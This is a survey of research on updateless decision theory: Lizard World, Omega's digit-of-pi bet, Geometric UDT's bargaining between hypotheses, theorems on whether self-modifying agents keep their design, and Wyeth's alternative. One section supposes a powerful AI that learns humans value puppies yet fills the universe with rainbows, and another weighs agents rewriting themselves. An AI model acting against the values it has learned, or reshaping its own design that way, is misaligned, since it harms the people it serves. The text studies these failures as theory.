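Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) can fail to learn even when its prior includes every relevant possibility. Suppose the prior gives equal chances to living on Earth, where Omega makes its offer, and living in Lizard World. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to act on updated beliefs, which on Earth means refusing Omega. If the reward is more than $4,950, the agent refuses Omega even after learning for certain that it is on Earth. If the prior gives Lizard World only a 1 per cent chance, a reward above $490,050 has the same effect.

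A commenter pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian may also act on a bizarre hypothesis, such as a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski thought that updateless agents have this problem significantly worse, because an updating agent's remedies do not help with Lizard World. Another commenter objected that for every world that rewards refusing, there might be one that punishes it. Demski conceded some overstatement but did not expect everything to cancel out, and thought that an agent with a broad prior would often act more on remote possibilities than on what it knows about its own situation. A prior over mathematics has the same problem, because it has to include impossible worlds, some of which may have absurd payoffs.

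Demski also imagines Omega returning every week, forever, with an offer based on the same digit. A standard updateless agent pays every time. A condition Demski calls Eventual Learning would stop this. As in policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at time t using its beliefs from an earlier time f(t), so it eventually takes every fact into account. Suppose f(t) is t/2 and Omega first reports the digit in week 30. The agent pays 30 times, in weeks 30 to 59, and then stops. At even odds, those payments are worth 30 × $4,950 = $148,500 in expectation, and they cost $3,000 if the digit is 0. The condition does not specify how fast f should grow.

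Demski does not fully endorse Eventual Learning. In the essay, an imagined Bayesian argues that an updateless agent departs from the locally best action only when it has a good reason, and that it has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski replies that a reason that looks good under the prior may still be bad. People can defer to probabilities they do not yet know, and if they are unsure which prior they endorse, they would want a machine acting for them to find out.

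A commenter on the essay replied that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones, because another agent might punish an agent for updating on anything, including which prior it endorses. Demski said that the agent could still accept such offers finitely often, or some fraction of the time, keeping part of the gain without sacrificing too much. The commenter agreed that this was possible over many offers, but said that the conflict remains in each one.

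### Puppies and rainbows

Slepnev doubted that an updateless agent has any trouble learning which prior or goal is correct. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. The agent only needs a prior under which the $100 is in whichever envelope the computation indicates. It then runs the computation and opens that envelope if it has time, and opens neither if it doesn't.

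Demski's answer became the main example in *Geometric UDT* (2025). In it, a powerful AI system knows that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and will find out which soon after someone switches it on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies. Each is worth 0 otherwise. The middle column of the table gives the expected value of each policy.

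| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whatever humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In this version the updateless agent learns what humans value and acts on it, as Slepnev expected. In the last column, the values also cover what happens in the other possible world. If humans value puppies, they also value the puppies that the AI would have made if humans had valued rainbows. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". Making only rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, compared with 95 for making whatever humans turn out to value. The updateless agent therefore fills the universe with rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

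Slepnev asked how such values could make sense. Demski answered that one world can contain facts about another. Arithmetic contains descriptions of computations that simulate other worlds, so anyone who cares about the results of abstract computations has values of this kind. For example, someone might care about the patterns that arise in the Game of Life, whether or not anyone runs it.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

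Geometric UDT divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, ..., H_k and treats them as the parties to a negotiation. Let V_i(π) be the expected utility of policy π under hypothesis H_i, and let β be the policy that an updating agent would follow. This policy is the fallback if the parties reach no agreement. The agent chooses the π that maximizes

[V₁(π) − V₁(β)] × [V₂(π) − V₂(β)] × ... × [V_k(π) − V_k(β)].

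This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. A commenter noticed that the product of two losses is positive, so the formula could select a policy that is worse for everyone. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes the usual way to prevent this, which is to first discard every option that leaves a party worse off than the fallback.

Demski also suggests weighting each hypothesis by its prior probability. If each factor has that probability as its exponent, splitting a hypothesis into two identical halves does not change the result. Without the weights, the split would count the hypothesis's gain twice.

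The rule does not allow the AI to make only rainbows in the nosy version, because that would reduce the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0. No policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, since every additional rainbow displaces a puppy. A trade would be possible if each product were worth twice as much when made in the other world. Making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world would then give gains of 90 and 100, and the rule would select that exchange.

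If the bargaining rule finds a policy, that policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better under one hypothesis without being worse under another. It therefore maximizes expected utility under some prior, though perhaps not the agent's original one. Demski distinguishes the agent's "honest" prior from the "fair" prior that the bargaining implies.

A commenter whose name the discussion's surviving text leaves out thought that making only rainbows was correct.

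One commenter argued that if both hypotheses give equal weight to both worlds, finding out which world is actual is pointless, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this is right if the even odds represent what people want, but not if they represent uncertainty about what people truly value, because making only rainbows would be catastrophic if people truly value puppies. The commenter answered that the second case reduces to the first when the hypotheses give weight to both worlds.

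Demski acknowledged that expected value favors rainbows here, but defended Geometric UDT with the guarantee that it serves people better whatever their true values are. That guarantee holds only in comparison with the updating policy, which Geometric UDT never does worse than. Compared with making only rainbows, Geometric UDT does better if people value puppies (90 versus 0) and worse if they value rainbows (100 versus 200).

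### Omega's bet as a bargain

Demski presents the rule for uncertain values but says it also applies to uncertainty about the correct prior. The following new calculations apply the rule to Omega's bet on a digit of pi. The fallback is to refuse to pay, since an updating agent that knows the digit is 0 keeps its money. Refusing has a value of zero under every hypothesis, so the gain from paying is its expected value.

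| How the prior is divided | Gain under first hypothesis | Gain under second hypothesis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The digit is 0" and "the digit is 1" | −$100 | $10,000 | Refuse |
| Two hypotheses about something else, each with even odds on the digit | $4,950 | $4,950 | Pay |
| One with even odds, one giving the digit 1 a chance of 1 in 1,000 | $4,950 | −$89.90 | Refuse |

The agent can assign each digit an overall probability of 1/2 in both of the first two rows and still make opposite decisions. In the first row, its "fair" prior must give the digit 1 a probability of at most 1/101, because refusing is the best policy only under such a prior. In the last row, a single well-informed hypothesis can block the payment even if its weight is small, because the rule discards any policy that does worse than the fallback under that hypothesis.

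So the partition has to do what the logical prior was meant to do. If the hypotheses are programs that predict everything, as in algorithmic probability, some of them will calculate pi correctly and block the payment. The agent will pay only if its designer divides the prior into hypotheses that each leave the digit uncertain but still describe how Omega's payments work.

Demski had already noticed in 2024 that bargaining doesn't work well for Omega's bet, because the branch that gains has nothing to offer the branch that pays, and imagined that paying might be part of a larger bargain. For example, suppose Omega also makes the reverse offer, asking for $100 if the digit is 1 and paying $10,000 if it is 0. Paying in both bets then gains $9,900 whichever digit is correct, so the agent accepts this policy even under the first partition.

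Demski acknowledges a further problem with hypotheses with exactly opposite goals. Any policy that improves on the fallback under one is worse than the fallback under the other, so permitted policies must leave both at the fallback, and the product is zero for every permitted policy. A single such pair therefore stops the rule from favoring policies that do better under the other hypotheses. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values.

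### When an updateless agent keeps its design

The imagined Bayesian in Demski's 2024 essay also objects that an agent that eventually updates has an incentive to make itself fully updateless. Demski replies that nobody had proved that a fully updateless agent would keep its own design. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that it would.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the agent's expected utility depends only on a policy's outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves the same way without it. The two have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee.

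Their other theorems concern an agent that evaluates one action at a time, still by its original prior. Such an agent can fail to coordinate its own actions. Suppose it presses a red or green button twice, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it assigns less than a one-third chance to its other press being green, it presses red, so it might want to modify itself to choose both presses together. The theorems have to assume that such failures don't occur.

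The most developed version also assumes that the agent knows its own decision rule, and that each self-modification fixes only one other action. A further assumption, called Faith in Joint Argmax, is that before the agent knows what its other choice will be, it values that choice at least as highly as the best one it could specify now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

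These conditions concern what the agent believes, and an agent with a bad prior can meet them. An agent that refuses Omega because of Lizard World can satisfy the first theorem and see no reason to change. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay had also questioned whether the fairness assumption is realistic. A person's decision to program an AI to do something may be correlated mostly with other people's decisions, whereas the AI's own decision a thousand years later may be correlated with those of other advanced AIs. The two decisions could then have different consequences even if they lead to the same action. Demski accepted that the theory needs an assumption to rule this out.

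Demski and colleagues call the initial prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", since a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They want an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever this is advantageous. Suppose Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and first shows the agent some practice tosses. On heads, Omega asks for $10, and on tails, it pays $100 to an agent that would have paid. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing these same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

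Applying this to mathematics requires deciding what counts as an observation. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's entire state of belief, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible list of probabilities. But a sentence that states all of an inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian Logical Induction" adds rules for these long sentences so that the agent can treat each change in its prices as an ordinary Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would support a theorem about reflective stability, but have not proved one.

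### Committing from present knowledge

Cole Wyeth raised the worry that an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. In 2025, Wyeth questioned whether an agent should defer to such a prior at all. Wyeth regards a prior that captures nothing about reality as a set of mistaken beliefs. An updating agent with a reasonable prior can usually recover from its mistakes, but an updateless one may not. Updateless decision theorists also disagree about how far back the agent should go when it asks what it would have committed to. If it goes back to before its creation, it has almost nothing to reason from.

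A reader recommended work by the statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who measure how incoherent an agent's probabilities are and show that updating by Bayes' theorem can reduce the incoherence. Wyeth thought this might explain how to learn a mathematical constant by random sampling, but that it left out the more powerful methods, in which known facts constrain what else could be true.

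Wyeth instead proposes an agent that uses evidential decision theory to choose its commitments, based on everything it knows at the time, including mathematics. If this agent considers Omega's bet before computing the digit, it commits to paying. If it already knows that the digit is 0, it refuses. It still needs a probability for the digit, but only when it commits, like the AI that writes a successor in Slepnev's argument, so a small prior would be enough.

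The agent could still commit too early, since it might start rewriting itself as soon as it exists, when it knows very little. Wyeth hopes that it would have to do a lot of mathematics, and so learn more, before concluding that it should rewrite itself, but by then it might also have computed the digit. Evidential decision theory is not reflectively stable either, so the agent might rewrite itself repeatedly and end up with a policy that nobody can understand. Benson-Tilsen makes much the same objection to small priors.
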